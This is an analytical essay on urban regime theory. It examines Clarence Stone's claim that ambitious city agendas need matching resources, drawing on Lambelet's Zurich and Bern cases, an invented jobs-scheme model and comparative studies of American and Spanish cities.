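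Needing more participants also makes an agenda harder to carry out when each one is hard to replace. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing what it promised. A plan that needs all five of its partners has a 59 per cent chance of going ahead, and one that needs all ten has a 35 per cent chance. But a plan that can proceed with any eight out of ten has a 93 per cent chance. An opportunity agenda needs thousands of residents, any one of whom can drop out without much harm, but it also needs particular schools, colleges, lenders and large employers, which can be impossible to replace.

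Rewards also arrive later and are harder to divide than those of a development agenda. A development agenda consists of many separate projects, each with its own contracts and fees. If opponents block one project, the coalition can change it or propose another, and its members still benefit from the rest. Business can pass some of its profit to politicians as campaign funds. Stone adds that benefits that are easy to divide can bridge racial and ideological differences, since two partners can share the contracts for a convention centre even if they disagree about everything else.

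Education and training produce few early benefits to distribute. In his interview with Desage and Mercure-Jolette, Stone compares such spending to repairing a house, where the owner pays now to avoid a larger bill later. The comparison makes a good case for the spending, but it also shows why politicians put it off. The main return is an avoided expense, so the mayor has no finished project to open or show voters.

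Stone quotes Machiavelli's observation that those who do well under existing arrangements fight a reform, while those who would gain from it defend it only half-heartedly, partly because people don't believe in new things until they have experienced them. Reformers therefore need support before people are readiest to give it. Stone advises undertaking small, concrete projects and showing how they can add up to something larger. This is hard to reconcile with his view that an opportunity programme has to be large and fast enough to change what a whole class of people expects. The two are compatible only if each early project is big enough to convince people, so for the hardest agenda even the first step may be expensive.

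### Why money is easier to use than trust or organisation

Stone accepts that resources can be non-material, such as skill, technical knowledge and the ability to inspire and organise people. But money has practical advantages apart from its unequal distribution. It is useful for almost any project, and its owner can move it from one to another. A bank that has lent money for a hotel can use the repayments for an office block. A tenants' leader who has spent ten years winning her neighbours' confidence will lose some of it if she backs a campaign they distrust, and it is of little use in parts of the city where nobody knows her.

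Money is also a good way to begin. Stone assumes that people respond mainly to what is familiar, immediate and concrete, and a payment is all three. Two strangers can agree a price and a date without liking each other, and a contract sets out what each owes if something goes wrong. Organisation and trust require people to have dealt with one another before, which strangers in a large, divided city have not. Money can help build relationships, since Stone thinks that people who trade repeatedly, face to face, may come to know and rely on each other. Trust can also attract money, for instance when a foundation gives a grant to a well-regarded neighbourhood group, but this usually takes longer.

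The resources an agenda needs also depend on the kind of task. In the 2020 interview, Stone contrasts land, which someone can transform unilaterally, with services, which require interaction with people. A hospital that wants to improve the health of nearby residents needs them to come to appointments and take part in its research. Many belong to groups that institutions have long neglected, so the hospital has to build a relationship with them. It can pay for a clinic and for staff to knock on doors, but the clinic will do little good if residents don't use it.

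Money therefore helps most with agendas that depend least on ordinary people's cooperation, and it helps less as agendas become more ambitious. Prestige has similar limits. After the 1996 Olympics, former president Jimmy Carter led an effort to help Atlanta's poorer neighbourhoods. Stone regards this effort as purely symbolic because it didn't strengthen local government or bring together organisations that spoke for the poor.

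Stone thinks these practical advantages largely explain why business is so prominent in city politics. Once people are used to making deals, further deals are easy to arrange. Businesses also have money ready for civic activity and managers who are used to working together for profit. If a city has no comparable way for residents to act together on schools or family life, he argues, business will lead by default. No one has to plan this or persuade the public that profit matters most.

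### When employers and pupils wait for each other

The hardest part of an opportunity agenda is the deadlock between institutions and poorer residents. Stone describes this deadlock only in words, but a small model shows why good intentions on both sides may not be enough to break it.

All the numbers here are invented. A city's employers offer guaranteed jobs to pupils who complete a training course. Pupils judge their chances by what happened to the class ahead of them, so the number who join each year is 90 per cent of the number of jobs offered the year before. If at least 300 pupils join, employers think the scheme is working and offer 1.25 jobs per pupil. If fewer join, employers doubt it is worth the trouble and offer only 0.5 jobs per pupil.

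| Jobs offered at the start | Pupils in year 1 | Jobs offered in year 1 | Pupils in year 2 | Jobs offered in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 90 | 81 | about 40 |
| 330 | 297 | about 149 | about 134 | about 67 |
| 340 | 306 | about 383 | about 344 | about 430 |
| 400 | 360 | 450 | 405 | about 506 |

The employers and pupils follow the same rules in every row, and only the number of jobs at the start differs. A scheme that starts with 340 jobs grows, while one that starts with 330 collapses. The dividing line is 300 divided by 0.9, or about 333 jobs. Below it, each side's experience confirms its doubts, though neither side is lazy or acting in bad faith. When a scheme starts with 200 jobs, 180 pupils train and only 90 jobs are waiting for them, so their younger brothers and sisters have good reason to stay away. The employers see the number of applicants fall and conclude that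 young people aren't interested.

Encouraging the pupils can't rescue the scheme that starts with 200 jobs, because even if every job attracted a pupil, only 200 would join and employers would still cut back. This supports Stone's objection to pep talks about hard work. More patient employers would rescue it. If 150 pupils satisfied them, rather than 300, the same 180 pupils would lead them to offer 225 jobs the following year. Outside money would also work. If a state government paid for 150 extra jobs at the start, 350 would be available, 315 pupils would join, and employers would offer about 394 jobs without further help. In the model a single payment is enough, but pupils who had seen earlier schemes fail would probably take longer to convince.

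A big start isn't sufficient either. Suppose pupils are more sceptical and take up only 70 per cent of the previous year's offers. Starting with 500 jobs, employers would offer about 438, then 383, then 134. Take-up stays above 300 for two years, so employers remain enthusiastic, but the number of jobs still falls each year. The scheme grows only if take-up is above 80 per cent, because 0.8 multiplied by 1.25 is one. A city therefore needs both enough jobs at the start and enough confidence among pupils to keep the numbers rising. Money can supply the jobs, but confidence depends more on families, friends and local organisations.

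The result depends heavily on the assumption that all employers lose interest at the same point. In a real city, some would persist with a handful of trainees and others would leave early, so the decline would be more gradual. If employers had no cut-off and always offered 1.25 jobs per pupil, even the start of 200 would grow, to 225 and then about 253. A small pilot's chance of success therefore depends on how employers respond to disappointing numbers, which a city can find out by asking them before it starts. It could also ask them to commit for several years whatever the take-up, which would remove the cut-off for as long as they kept the promise.

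### Goals that people stop pursuing

A shortage of resources can affect an agenda before anyone tries to carry it out, because people come to want what looks feasible. Stone describes a loop, much like the one between employers and pupils, in which support makes a cause more achievable and a cause that looks achievable attracts support. People who leave a hopeless cause to put their effort into something else may still think the cause is good.

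What officials want shifts in the same way. Stone argues that Mayor Lee and his staff in New Haven wanted to rebuild the downtown partly because the means to do it were already available. A comparable effort on education would have had no federal money or business partners available, and Stone's account suggests that it never became a rival programme that Lee's coalition had to defeat.

This sets Stone apart from both sides of an old dispute. Radical critics of pluralism argued that dominant groups had taught poorer people to accept their situation. The pluralist Nelson Polsby replied that analysts who talk of false consciousness are imposing their own values, and that no one should second-guess what citizens say they prefer. Stone doesn't need to assume that anyone was deceived. People may correctly judge that their city can't provide decent jobs for everyone who finishes school, and turn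 their attention to a playground, which it can provide. But if he is right, their silence about jobs is poor evidence that they don't care about them.

Silence is also poor evidence that people want a policy. People drop goals for other reasons, such as learning that a policy was a bad idea, and an observer who attributes every abandoned goal to a lack of means can never be proved wrong. The best evidence would come from a change in means. If a grant or a new partner makes a neglected goal look possible and support for it quickly revives, people had probably given up on it because it seemed infeasible. If nobody responds, they may not have wanted it, although residents who have been let down before might also wait to see whether the offer is real.

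Some people do commit themselves to causes with poor prospects. Stone mentions Martin Luther King, who gave up comfort and safety, and suggests that a large and noble cause can attract people even without small material rewards. He thinks leaders have to persuade followers that a goal is achievable and timely as well as worthy. Jones-Correa and Wong (2015), in *Whose Politics?*, object that Stone still makes a city's capacity to confront its gravest problems depend on elite participants with resources. They argue that neighbourhood organisations, nonprofits, labour movements and immigrant groups can sustain political work of their own and offer cities alternative agendas. This is a fair correction to any suggestion that goals without wealthy backers must vanish. Such groups can keep a goal alive for years until the means to achieve it turn up, though carrying it out would still take the resources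 the task requires.

Groups with few resources are the most exposed to this kind of loss. Stone (2009) writes that many localities have a "permanent minority" of people who are disconnected from the mainstream of governance even where elections are open and contested. Election results don't show what these people have given up, because nobody has to vote against a goal that no candidate proposes. In the invented jobs scheme that began with 200 offers, about 36 pupils would join in the third year, down from 180 in the first. If the council then closed the scheme, it could truthfully say that hardly anyone had applied.

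## Finding who holds each resource and what they want for it

Once a researcher has listed what an agenda needs, the next step is to find out who holds each resource and what they would want in return. Regime scholars offer little help with this. Lambelet (2019), in *Filling in the Resource Gap of Urban Regime Analysis*, complains that they treat exchange as what holds a coalition together but seldom specify what the partners exchange. Most give an open list of resources and say that the relevant ones depend on the agenda. Dahl defined a resource as anything that can influence another person's behaviour, and by that definition almost everybody holds some.

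The complaint is slightly unfair to Stone, who named the resources that development needs and said what more each harder agenda requires. But his lists don't show who holds each resource, and a council that owns the building land will strike a different bargain from one that has to ask a railway company for it.

### Five resources, traced project by project

The political scientist Lambelet studied large building projects in Zurich and Bern since 2000. He considered only five resources, all of which mattered in Stone's account of Atlanta. "Land" covers ownership and rights of use, such as a long lease. "Law" means using any legal rule. Public authorities do most of this, but a neighbour can do it too by challenging a planning decision in court. "Money" is what an actor can pay and does pay. "Expertise" is the know-how of an actor's staff, so a city has expertise in urban development only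 if its planning office employs skilled architects and planners. "Democratic support" is the ability to win an election, a council vote or a popular ballot. It matters a great deal in Switzerland, where citizens can force a referendum.

A resource exchange is a trade in which each partner gives access to something it controls and the other needs. Under Lambelet's definition, neither partner can have had access to what the other offers before the trade. A city that already has enough land has no reason to trade for a landowner's land. Partners can also contribute the same resource, as when a city and a company share the cost of a new railway line. Lambelet calls this joint mobilisation.

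For each project, he worked out who had supplied each of the five resources. He used press articles, annual reports, project agreements, council minutes and ballot documents, and between April 2013 and February 2015 he conducted 24 interviews with mayors, officials, company representatives, councillors and opponents of the projects. The interviews covered things a contract wouldn't record, such as what a partner was afraid of. He counts a city as having a regime only if the same pattern of exchange recurs in several major projects.

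### Zurich: the railway company owns the land

Between 1969 and 2001, planners spent 80 million Swiss francs on schemes for the area around Zurich's main station, none of which succeeded. Almost all the land there belonged to the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), which could easily clear its unused tracks. SBB is a limited company owned by the federal government, which wanted it to earn money from its property. Soon after the 2002 city elections, SBB approached the city about building a business district called Europaallee. It had land, money and construction expertise, but it knew how fiercely people had fought over the site and wanted the city's cooperation from the start.

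The city's leaders had their own reasons to agree, since some businesses saw the decades of failed planning as proof that the authorities couldn't manage development, and most residents thought the area around the station was unsafe. The two sides jointly held an international architectural competition, and within six months they had a design and an agreed land-use plan.

The city let SBB build 322,300 square metres of floor space, about 58,000 (22 per cent) more than the zoning law would normally have allowed. It also gave up tax revenue on the increase in land value. In return, SBB paid for the streets and squares, which the city would normally have built, and agreed to hold an architectural competition for every building, with city planners on the jury.

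SBB and the city put the deal into a private land-use plan, which in theory the council had to accept or reject whole. The left-wing parties had the majority needed to reject it and threatened to do so unless it included more housing. SBB then raised the share of housing in two buildings from 20 to 40 per cent, but it gave up little, because it reached that share with a hotel and a luxury residence for older people, which the canton's rules count as housing. The council approved the plan unanimously in January 2006.

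Local residents, who feared gentrification and objected that SBB would take all the profit, collected enough signatures for a referendum. In September 2006, 65.5 per cent of voters backed the plan. SBB had been so confident that it had already signed a lease with a teacher-training college. Some opponents then went to the cantonal court and lost. But the criticism of Europaallee led SBB and the city to make a third of the homes affordable when they planned new housing at Altstetten.

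Lambelet regards SBB as the stronger partner because SBB determined where and how fast the city built, and kept the large gains in land value. The city saved money and got better architecture.

### Bern: the city owns the land

In Bern, public bodies own 64 per cent of the land. The municipality owns 22 per cent and the Burgergemeinde owns 32 per cent. The Burgergemeinde is a civic corporation that the canton recognises as a public body, although it has no democratic mandate. The municipality has good relations with the Burgergemeinde and has been buying land since the 1960s, so it seldom needs to ask a private owner for a site.

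Its most important project was Wankdorf-City, an office district beside a new suburban station. The canton had set a traffic quota for each development area and stopped issuing building permits once an area reached it, so landowners had good reason to build before their neighbours did. The city rezoned the area around the station for denser building, which made its own plots more valuable, and drew up a land-use plan. Only the city's payment towards the station required a popular vote, but the city put all three measures to voters as one package, which 86 per cent approved in February 2003.

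The city then found its investors. SBB, Swiss Post and the construction firm Losinger-Marazzi agreed to put their headquarters there. The city leased the land and paid for roads and utilities, while its partners took on the cost and risk of the buildings. The station cost the city 7.3 million francs, and the tax on the rise in land values brought in about 9 million, not counting rent.

SBB took part in both cities with much the same money and skills, but it led the development in Zurich, while in Bern it rented a site that the city had already planned. Land ownership is the obvious explanation, but the timing of the ballots also differed. Bern's leaders negotiated after winning theirs, whereas Zurich's had to defend a finished deal.

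Bern's control had limits too. Voters rejected a project on the green Viererfeld site in 2004 but accepted a new version in 2016, by 53 per cent, after the city had worked with local associations and made half the homes affordable.

### Atlanta's exchange and two types of regime

Lambelet reads Stone's account of Atlanta in the same terms, so the three cities can stand side by side.

| Resource | Atlanta, 1946–1988 | Zurich since 2000 | Bern since 2000 |
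|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Business elite | SBB | City |
| Law | City hall | Jointly mobilised | City |
| Money | Business elite | SBB | Jointly mobilised |
| Expertise | Business elite | Planning jointly, construction from SBB | Planning from the city, construction from investors |
| Democratic support | City hall | City | City |

Atlanta's city hall needed investment from the business elite, which in turn needed city hall's support. Wang (2018), in *The Extent of Policy Integration and the Formation of Urban Regimes*, explains that the elite's development projects depended on one another and would take years, so an unfriendly city government could have endangered all of them. Some of the expertise came from professionals in organisations that business leaders had set up, such as Central Atlanta Progress. In return for votes, the black middle class gained the end of segregation in public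 places and transport, and jobs as teachers and police officers. Pierre reports that Mayor Andrew Young saw his job as getting white residents a share of the power and black residents a share of the money.

The table simplifies Atlanta, because a good deal of the money for rebuilding came from Washington.

Lambelet calls Zurich's arrangement a PRIVATE-public regime and Bern's a PUBLIC-private regime, capitalizing the stronger side. In the first type, a private partner starts the project, the two sides shape the rules together, and the city then wins approval for a package that is hard to change. In the second, the city starts the project on its own land and gets voters' approval early, and investors join only when it is time to build. He thinks the Zurich type resembles Stone's Atlanta in several ways.

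Lambelet prefers to classify regimes by exchange because agendas no longer distinguish them well. The coalitions in both cities began with plain growth projects and later added parks, affordable homes and consultation, largely to keep winning ballots. Under Stone's types both would be development regimes, and a researcher might miss that a landowner led one and the city government led the other. Lambelet also argues that resources are easier than actors to compare across countries. Atlanta, for example, has no Burgergemeinde, but it does have landowners.

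This is a good reason to record the exchange, but a weaker reason to drop the agenda. Lambelet's five resources suit building projects better than school compacts, though he expects later researchers to add to the list. The agenda still determines which resources to trace. Both his cities were pursuing growth, so they can't show whether the same exchanges would support a harder agenda.

### Can the holder leave?

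A holder's strength depends on what would happen if it refused to cooperate, so it helps to check whether the holder can leave, whether the city can replace it, and whether anyone can compel it.

Richard King Mellon, the financier behind the rebuilding of downtown Pittsburgh in the 1940s, thought he couldn't leave. "We have a lot of property here," he said. "We can't very well move out the banks." Strom, in *Rethinking the Politics of Downtown Development*, tested this kind of claim. She listed the 147 companies that had belonged to the leading downtown business organisations in Philadelphia, Baltimore and Atlanta between 1960 and 1970, and looked for them in 2006. Of these, 38 were still in their city, 15 were in its suburbs, and 52 had closed, moved away or sold out to a company based elsewhere. She couldn't trace the other 42 and suspects that most are defunct.

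All twelve law firms were still in their regions, but only one of the thirteen retailers was. Banks had seemed tied to their regions because federal rules made it hard for them to operate elsewhere. After the government relaxed those rules, national banks bought many of the local ones.

Something similar happened in Bern. In the late 1990s the Swiss parliament turned SBB and Swiss Post into companies that no longer had to stay in the capital, and both considered moving their headquarters. The city badly wanted to keep them, so Lambelet's description of a local government able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers fits later investors better than these two companies. When a law keeps a partner in place, a researcher should ask who could change the law.

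A resource holder gains influence by threatening to leave but usually loses it after leaving. A discussion paper from the Brookings Institution (2006) describes how groups of local chief executives used to commit company money and their own deal-making skills to a city's needs at short notice. Mergers then reduced the number of chief executives with a personal commitment to their home town. A national bank may go on lending in the city after a takeover, but the local executive who could quickly pledge its money has gone. It therefore helps to check the firm, its assets and its decision-makers separately. For example, SBB could have moved its headquarters out of Bern, but it couldn't move its land in Zurich.

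### Can the city replace it?

After its 2003 ballot, Bern could choose among investors. It began with firms it knew well and later added the insurer Die Mobiliar and the property company Swiss Prime Site. Zurich had no such choice, since one company, SBB, owned the land by the station. SBB didn't need to threaten to leave, because nobody else could build there if it refused.

A city may also have to replace partners it would rather have kept. *Regime network restructuring in Akron, Ohio, 1975-2009* tracks the boards of local companies and civic organisations over three decades of industrial decline. It concludes that the city had to turn to less traditional partners from outside the private sector. Such partners may not bring the same resources. A university, for example, can offer land and staff but doesn't lend money to shopkeepers.

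New partners also want different things. Strom finds that leaders from nonprofits and the property industry now dominate downtown business organisations, while downtowns have shifted towards entertainment, culture and housing. It is hard to say how much the new leaders caused this shift, because falling demand for offices would have encouraged it anyway.

### Can anyone compel it?

Compulsion works best on land, which can't be moved and serves the same purpose whoever owns it. How readily governments can compel owners to give it up depends on the country. Swiss law protects property strongly, and Lambelet expects land to matter slightly less in places like France, where governments expropriate owners more regularly. Expertise would be much harder to compel, since reluctant specialists can do poor work.

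When a city can't compel a landowner, a higher level of government may be able to. Zurich couldn't order SBB to build, but the federal government, as SBB's owner, could demand that it earn money from property. That demand is why SBB became interested in Europaallee.

Officials can't compel voters in a free ballot, but they can influence the result by choosing when and how to ask. Bern's government picked a site with no housing next to it, so there were no neighbours to object, and held the vote before it had chosen investors. Zurich's voters had to accept or reject a complete agreement. Voters in both cities had a veto but little chance to bargain over the details.

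### When a city owns what business usually supplies

The political scientist David Imbroscio objected in 1998 that regime theory treats the division of labour between state and market as fixed, with business contributing economic resources and officials contributing political ones. But cities own airports, stadiums and transport systems, and could take on more of the economic role themselves.

Stone's 1993 article gives government a larger role in the economy than Imbroscio's objection suggests. Stone wrote that private decisions guide the economy "mainly, but not exclusively", that government and business activities are heavily intertwined, and that politics created the market economy and can still modify it. But in his main examples, officials have to obtain investment from somebody else, so Imbroscio had a point about how people use the theory.

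Imbroscio (1998) argued in *The necessity of urban regime change* that correcting the injustices of cities required a fundamental change of regime, which Stone appeared to think unnecessary. This is hard to reconcile with Stone's own account of the opportunity agenda, which requires partners and resources that hardly any American city has brought together. In *Overcoming the neglect of economics in urban regime theory*, Imbroscio (2003) then called for research into alternative economic strategies for cities. Stone replied that this programme didn't connect ideas with political action. Even an excellent plan for public ownership needs someone with the means and the motive to carry it out.

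In Bern, the city government came to hold resources that Stone's examples usually place in private hands. It built up expertise by hiring managers who had worked for property developers. When councillors objected to Losinger-Marazzi's early role in planning one site, the city bought the land and took over the planning. Lambelet says that Bern comes close to a "local-statist" regime, a type that Imbroscio had described in theory but that had never proved viable in America.

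Public ownership of land got Bern better terms with investors, but it took decades of buying land, and four successful votes on Wankdorf-City alone. The city still needed outside money because it had run up a debt of 324.8 million francs in ten years and didn't want the financial risk of building office blocks.

### Mistakes in identifying holders

The most common mistake is to treat "business" as one holder of resources. In *Business community structures and urban regimes*, de Socio (2007) traced which organisations shared directors in 24 US cities and looked for typical mixes of companies and civic bodies. He found three, which roughly matched development, caretaker and progressive regimes ("caretaker" is close to Stone's maintenance type). The cities generally fell into the types that earlier case studies had assigned to them. This is a correlation, and firms may shape a city's policies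 while those policies also attract certain firms. Either way, a researcher should name the firms and say what each one contributes, because a bank, a department store and a law firm control different things and don't always want the same policy.

Atlanta is a misleading model here because its business leaders were unusually united. Pierre quotes Stone's view that an alliance with them also overcame much of the rivalry among elected officials. Stone attributed the business leaders' unity to their small numbers and shared norms. Wang also attributes it to insecurity, because they had committed so much to one set of linked projects that they couldn't spread their risks. Business leaders can be this united, but claims that they are need evidence.

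Treating "the city" as a single actor can be just as misleading. At Altstetten, Zurich's council rejected a land exchange in a project that the city's executive was planning with SBB. Councillors and voters can withhold the democratic support that officials promise.

It can also be hard to say whether a resource holder is public or private. Lambelet counts SBB as private because its property division has to make a profit, but he acknowledges that the company as a whole is better understood as semipublic. If SBB were counted as public, Europaallee would be a deal between a city and a federal company, and Zurich would no longer be a clear case of a PRIVATE-public regime. The record of who supplied what would stay the same, so it makes sense to write it down before choosing a label.

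What a resource holder wants can change. SBB blocked the Wankdorf station for ten years, then changed its mind when it realised that a station would let it profit from nearby property.

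## Checking the claim against the record of cities

If Stone's matching condition holds, cities that took on harder agendas should have needed more kinds of resources, and coalitions that lacked what their agendas required should have failed. There is less evidence about the harder agendas. Scholars have studied development regimes closely for decades, but their knowledge of progressive government comes from a few unusual cities, and their knowledge of opportunity expansion comes from places that only partly achieved it.

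### Development: New Haven, Atlanta and Kalamazoo

New Haven under Mayor Lee fits the claim well. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger, in a passage that Stone quotes, credited the survival of the Church Street project, a major part of Lee's redevelopment, to four advantages: technical skill, a talent for public relations, Lee's control of his government and party, and his alliance with businessmen and Yale. These overlap largely with the five resources Stone lists for development. Technical skill is development expertise, control of the government put the city's legal powers behind the project, and the alliance brought investors and their contacts. Wolfinger omits federal subsidy, which Stone thinks mattered a lot. Public relations isn't on Stone's list, though it presumably helped contain the opposition.

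New Haven can't test Stone's types, only illustrate them, because he had the city in mind when he drew them up, nearly twenty years after Wolfinger published in 1974. New Haven also shows that a "viable" regime may not get good results. Lee's coalition met the matching condition by holding together and continuing to rebuild, but the rebuilding ran into delays and its results were uneven. Stone thinks the city paid too little attention to rehousing the fifth of its residents whom it displaced.

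The main evidence from Atlanta is the durability of its coalition. In 2015, Stone listed the changes that the partnership of white business leaders and the black middle class had survived: a large annexation, a shift in the racial balance of the population, the desegregation of schools, transport and public places, and the remaking of the city's land use. He adds that the coalition became possible only because federal courts had ended the white primary, which had kept black voters out of the contests that decided Southern elections. So one of the coalition's essential resources, black votes, depended on a decision that nobody in Atlanta controlled.

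Long survival is weak evidence for the matching condition, since a coalition might last for other reasons, such as a lack of rivals. Comparing two programmes within Atlanta is more useful. The coalition that rebuilt the downtown was also in place when the mayor made his 1966 housing promise, which largely failed. Business leaders put their money and influence behind the rebuilding but not the housing. However, they also disliked the idea of low-income housing inside the city. We can't tell whether the housing programme failed because nobody supplied the resources or because powerful people worked against it, and only the first explanation would be distinctive evidence for Stone.

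Scholars also disagree about what Atlanta's coalition achieved for poorer black residents. Stone and the political scientist Adolph Reed concluded that the black middle class took most of the gains. Another political scientist, Richard Keiser, called the claim that working-class residents didn't benefit an "empirically incorrect distortion of reality", and pointed to better services, more hiring by black-owned firms and a gradual reduction in police brutality. *Black Political Incorporation under Neoliberalism*, an essay that sides with Reed and Stone, grants that these gains were real but objects that Keiser measures them against the segregationist governments that came before, and leaves out the homes and jobs that working-class residents lost to downtown development. That criticism of his accounting seems right, but Keiser's evidence still shows that a development regime can deliver some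 benefits to poorer residents without mobilising them on the scale that Stone's hardest agenda demands.

The referendum defeat in Kalamazoo, a much smaller city in Michigan, complicates a simple reading of Stone's ranking. Development is supposed to require almost nothing from ordinary residents, but here small property owners stopped it. State or local rules gave them a yes-or-no ballot, so they didn't need investors, planners or a share in the governing coalition. Blocking a programme evidently takes far fewer resources than carrying one out, and the ranking covers only the latter.

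### Progressive cities and the power to block

San Francisco's progressives took advantage of this difference. Opponents of high-rise offices lost several ballots before voters narrowly approved Proposition M in November 1986, which in effect halved the limit on new office space to 475,000 square feet a year. Neighbourhood groups and environmentalists supplied the volunteers and the votes. Stone cites the city as a place where regulation depends directly on mass support, because the referendum is the main instrument of regulation there.

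The political scientist Richard DeLeon called the outcome an "antiregime" because the progressives were strong enough to stop business from remaking the city but couldn't form a governing coalition of their own. Art Agnos, whom they helped elect mayor in 1987, divided his supporters by backing a new ballpark and waterfront development, and he lost office after one term. This supports Stone's view that positive goals need partners whom restriction alone doesn't attract. It doesn't support his view that a progressive agenda needs everything that development needs, at least for the half of the agenda that consists of limits. A cap on office construction takes legal authority and a majority, but it doesn't need developers' cooperation.

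In Santa Monica, a California city where most households rented, voters adopted strict rent control in 1979, and a renters' organisation won a majority on the city council two years later. Rent control also lost the city few partners. It applied to existing buildings, which landlords could not move, so their usual threat to invest elsewhere had less force. But the city lacked the legal authority to override the state. In 1995 California passed a law that let landlords raise the rent to the market level when a tenant moved out. New York City met the same obstacle when it proposed a tax on its richest residents to pay for preschool places. The state refused, and the city settled for a grant that Clavel and Goldsmith call a "half-loaf" and expect to be temporary.

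Burlington, Vermont, is the best example of a progressive government that built up its resources after taking office. Bernie Sanders won the mayor's office in 1981 by ten votes, and the aldermen at first refused to confirm his appointments, so he began with an electoral coalition and little else. Over four two-year terms, his allies won more seats, and his administration hired its own planners and put $200,000 into a community land trust, which keeps homes affordable by retaining ownership of the land under them. A larger plan to rebuild the waterfront was less successful. In 1985 a bond to help fund it won a majority of the vote but not the two-thirds it needed. When Sanders left in 1989, one of his officials succeeded him.

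All three cities had plenty of educated volunteers, which fits Stone's observation that American progressive government depends on the middle class. Their records give less support to his cumulative lists of the resources each regime type needs. Santa Monica's rent control and San Francisco's office cap needed an organised public but little private investment, while Burlington's waterfront needed everything on the list.

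### Opportunity: Baltimore and Chicago

No American city has had a full opportunity regime, so the top of Stone's ranking relies on evidence from two places that attempted parts of one. In Baltimore, a church-based organisation called BUILD (Baltimoreans United in Leadership Development) spent years organising residents of poorer neighbourhoods. In the 1980s it persuaded the main business association and the school system to back a scheme that offered graduates with good attendance help with jobs and college. In 1994, together with a public employees' union, it won a law requiring city contractors to pay at least $6.10 an hour, rising in steps to $7.70.

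Stone wrote in 1993 that BUILD had gained a place in Baltimore's governing coalition. The scheme for graduates depended on employers, who could offer as many or as few openings as they liked, while the wage law depended on the city's authority over its own contracts, which the council could use without asking employers in general for anything. Helping poorer workers through the wage law therefore took fairly few resources, which no one would have expected from a ranking by regime type. But the law covered only people who worked for city contractors.

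Chicago's attempt began with an enormous voter registration drive, after which Harold Washington became the city's first black mayor in 1983, with support from Latino voters and some white liberals. The drive had to overcome a lot of neglect. Trounstine (2006), in *Dominant Regimes and the Demise of Urban Democracy*, compared wards that the city's long-ruling Democratic organisation had favoured with wards that it hadn't. Between 1931 and 1977, turnout among registered voters fell from 82 to 28 per cent in five heavily black wards, and from 95 to 60 per cent in three wards at the core of the organisation.

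Washington won the election, but a bloc of 29 of the 50 aldermen opposed him and controlled most council decisions until special elections in 1986. He died in November 1987, seven months after voters re-elected him. The case shows that mass electoral mobilisation can't substitute for the other resources, since for three years the mayor didn't even control the city's legal authority. We can't tell from it whether he could have succeeded with the support of the council, the employers and the colleges.

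Baltimore and Chicago are consistent with Stone's claim but don't test it. A test would need at least one opportunity coalition that had the resources on his list, to see whether it did better than those that lacked them.

### Reading viability off success

Circular reasoning about "commensurate" resources is hard to avoid in cases like these, because a writer who knows that Burlington's waterfront bond failed can always name a missing resource afterwards. The definition of a regime adds to the problem because, as Smith explains it, a regime's power lies in what it can accomplish, so a group that achieved nothing hardly counts as a regime.

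Dowding, a political scientist sympathetic to the approach, thinks Stone's book on Atlanta avoids this trap because it answers a specific question: why did politicians with different electoral supporters build similar governing coalitions? Jackson and Young could have governed differently, and the book explains why they ended up with much the same partners. Dowding argues that adding more types of regime makes the analysis more descriptive and less explanatory, and he recommends studying what makes collective action possible in each setting. His criticism is stronger against the four types as labels than against the lists of required resources, because a city's record could contradict those lists.

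A related problem is that scholars write books about coalitions that lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 mayors each try to put together a coalition and 80 of them have the resources their agendas require. If resources make no difference and half of each group succeeds, 40 of the 50 successful coalitions will have adequate resources. A scholar who studied only the successes might take this as strong support for Stone, but 40 of the 50 failures had adequate resources too.

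Kalamazoo, San Francisco and Atlanta's housing promise are valuable cases because each is a documented failure or partial failure. Most failed agendas probably leave less evidence than a referendum result or a published target.

### Fourteen American cities compared

The most systematic American comparison is Kilburn's *Explaining U.S. Urban Regimes* (2004). Kilburn used published case studies of 14 cities to examine why some had progressive regimes while others had developmental or caretaker ones. He considered two market conditions (the city's fiscal resources and how easily local capital could move) and two democratic conditions (civic participation and whether residents elected councillors by ward).

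His method, qualitative comparative analysis, is designed for sets of cases too small for ordinary statistics. In the simplest version, the researcher records whether each condition is present in each city, then looks for combinations of conditions that always go with the outcome. A condition is necessary if every city with the outcome has it, and sufficient if every city that has it also has the outcome. The invented cities below show how a condition can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still matter.

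| City | Strong tax base | Firms tied to the city | Active civic groups | Ward elections | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No | Progressive |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes | Progressive |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No | Development |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes | Maintenance |

In this table, a strong tax base is neither necessary for a progressive regime, since B is progressive without one, nor sufficient, since C has one and isn't progressive. The same is true of the other three conditions. But a strong tax base combined with active civic groups always occurs with a progressive regime, and so do ward elections combined with firms that can't easily leave. An analyst who examined the conditions one at a time would miss both combinations.

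In the real cities Kilburn studied, none of his four conditions was necessary or sufficient for a progressive regime, but three combinations of market and democratic conditions accounted for the progressive cities. He could therefore reject both the idea that a city needs a strong tax base before it can try progressive government and the idea that an active citizenry is enough.

The combinations deserve more caution. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so 14 cities must leave at least two combinations empty. If no two cities with the same combination have different regimes, a researcher can always find some set of combinations that fits every case. This explanation is reasonably compact because it needs only three combinations, but testing whether it holds more widely would require other cities.

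Kilburn's study also doesn't test the matching condition, because his conditions describe the city, not the resources a particular coalition gathered. A coalition in a rich city may have no access to its wealth, while one in a poor city may have a large federal grant. His outcome is the type of regime a city had, not whether the regime delivered its programme. To test Stone's claim, he would have needed to include cities that attempted a progressive agenda and failed, and to record the resources each coalition had at the start.

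Stone lists the capacity to organise citizens among the things a progressive agenda needs, but Kilburn found that a progressive regime didn't need civic participation. Perhaps a few well-organised groups can supply that capacity in a city where most residents take little part. If not, Stone's list is wrong on this point.

A study of 18 Spanish cities points the other way. In *The Politics of Urban Regime Contention*, Bua and Ryan asked why some left-wing coalitions that grew out of social movements established themselves in city halls after 2015 and others didn't. They used a version of the same method in which a city can partly meet a condition. Civic capacity was necessary, but no factor was sufficient on its own. In smaller cities, strength on the council and healthy finances made up for hostile governments at higher levels. In larger cities, the coalitions needed allies at those levels.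 Capital mobility explained little, which Bua and Ryan attribute to Spanish institutions that even out the money available to different cities.

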